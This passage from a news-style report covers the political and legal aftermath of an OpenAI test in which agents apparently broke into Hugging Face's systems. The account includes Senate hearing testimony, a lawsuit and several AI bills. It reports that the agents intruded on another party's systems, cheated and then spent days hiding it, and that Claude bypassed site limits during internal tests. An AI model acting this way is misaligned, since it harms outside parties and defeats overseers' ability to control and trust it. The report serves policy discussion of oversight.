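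Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This was a stronger step than better monitoring, but it makes tests less realistic for models that people will use on the live web. It also does not cover ordinary internal use, where some of the unintended actions took place.

The link to Hugging Face is less direct in October than in July. Anthropic presented its October report as part of an effort to publish more often about its models' behaviour, and compared the cases with its own earlier incidents. Those incidents came to light because of OpenAI's disclosure, but the new actions on real websites gave Anthropic a separate reason to restrict access.

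### Congress and the courts

In September, members of a US Senate homeland security subcommittee wrote to Sam Altman asking for answers about the breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026) describes separate requests from Republicans and Democrats.

At about the same time, OpenAI was asking Congress to pass mandatory national rules with independent assessment, incident reporting and tests that a model must pass before release, as Stanciuc (2026) reported on 10 September in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. The request seemed at odds with Alex Bores's complaint in July about the company's lobbying in New York.

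On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the intrusion broke the state's computer-access law. The group is not asking for money but wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

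The subcommittee held its hearing the next day and used the Hugging Face incident as its main example. Its Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, said Altman had declined to appear. Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test and that those on the message board had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Painter described the attack as "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious effort. He said the agents had found ways to cheat and then spent days trying to hide it. OpenAI's August account had put more emphasis on the agents' search for answers.

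Hawley wanted AI companies to pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that existing negligence and consumer protection laws might already apply, but that criminal laws usually require proof that a person intended the act. That is an obstacle here, since nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Ohm urged Congress to consider making companies liable for physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure even when they were not careless, a rule known as strict liability. That rule would probably not have covered the July intrusion unless the law treated Hugging Face as critical infrastructure.

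Senators disagreed about whether the United States could risk slowing down. Republican Joni Ernst said China would not pause if American companies did. Democrat Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. Democrat Andy Kim worried that many incidents never become public. Anthropic's late discovery of its January case supports his concern.

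### The December bills

By early December, Congress had three serious proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues do not present the incident as the reason for any of them.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That requirement would not have stopped the main model in the July intrusion, because OpenAI never planned to release it. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

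The SAFE AI Act addresses the events of July most directly. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use, and would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against others. Under the second rule, Hugging Face could have held OpenAI liable even if OpenAI had not been careless. But the bill is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

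The White House has set a much earlier deadline of 31 December for developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors. Under OpenAI's August plan, an internal safety group and a committee of its foundation's board were responsible for overseeing the new measures.
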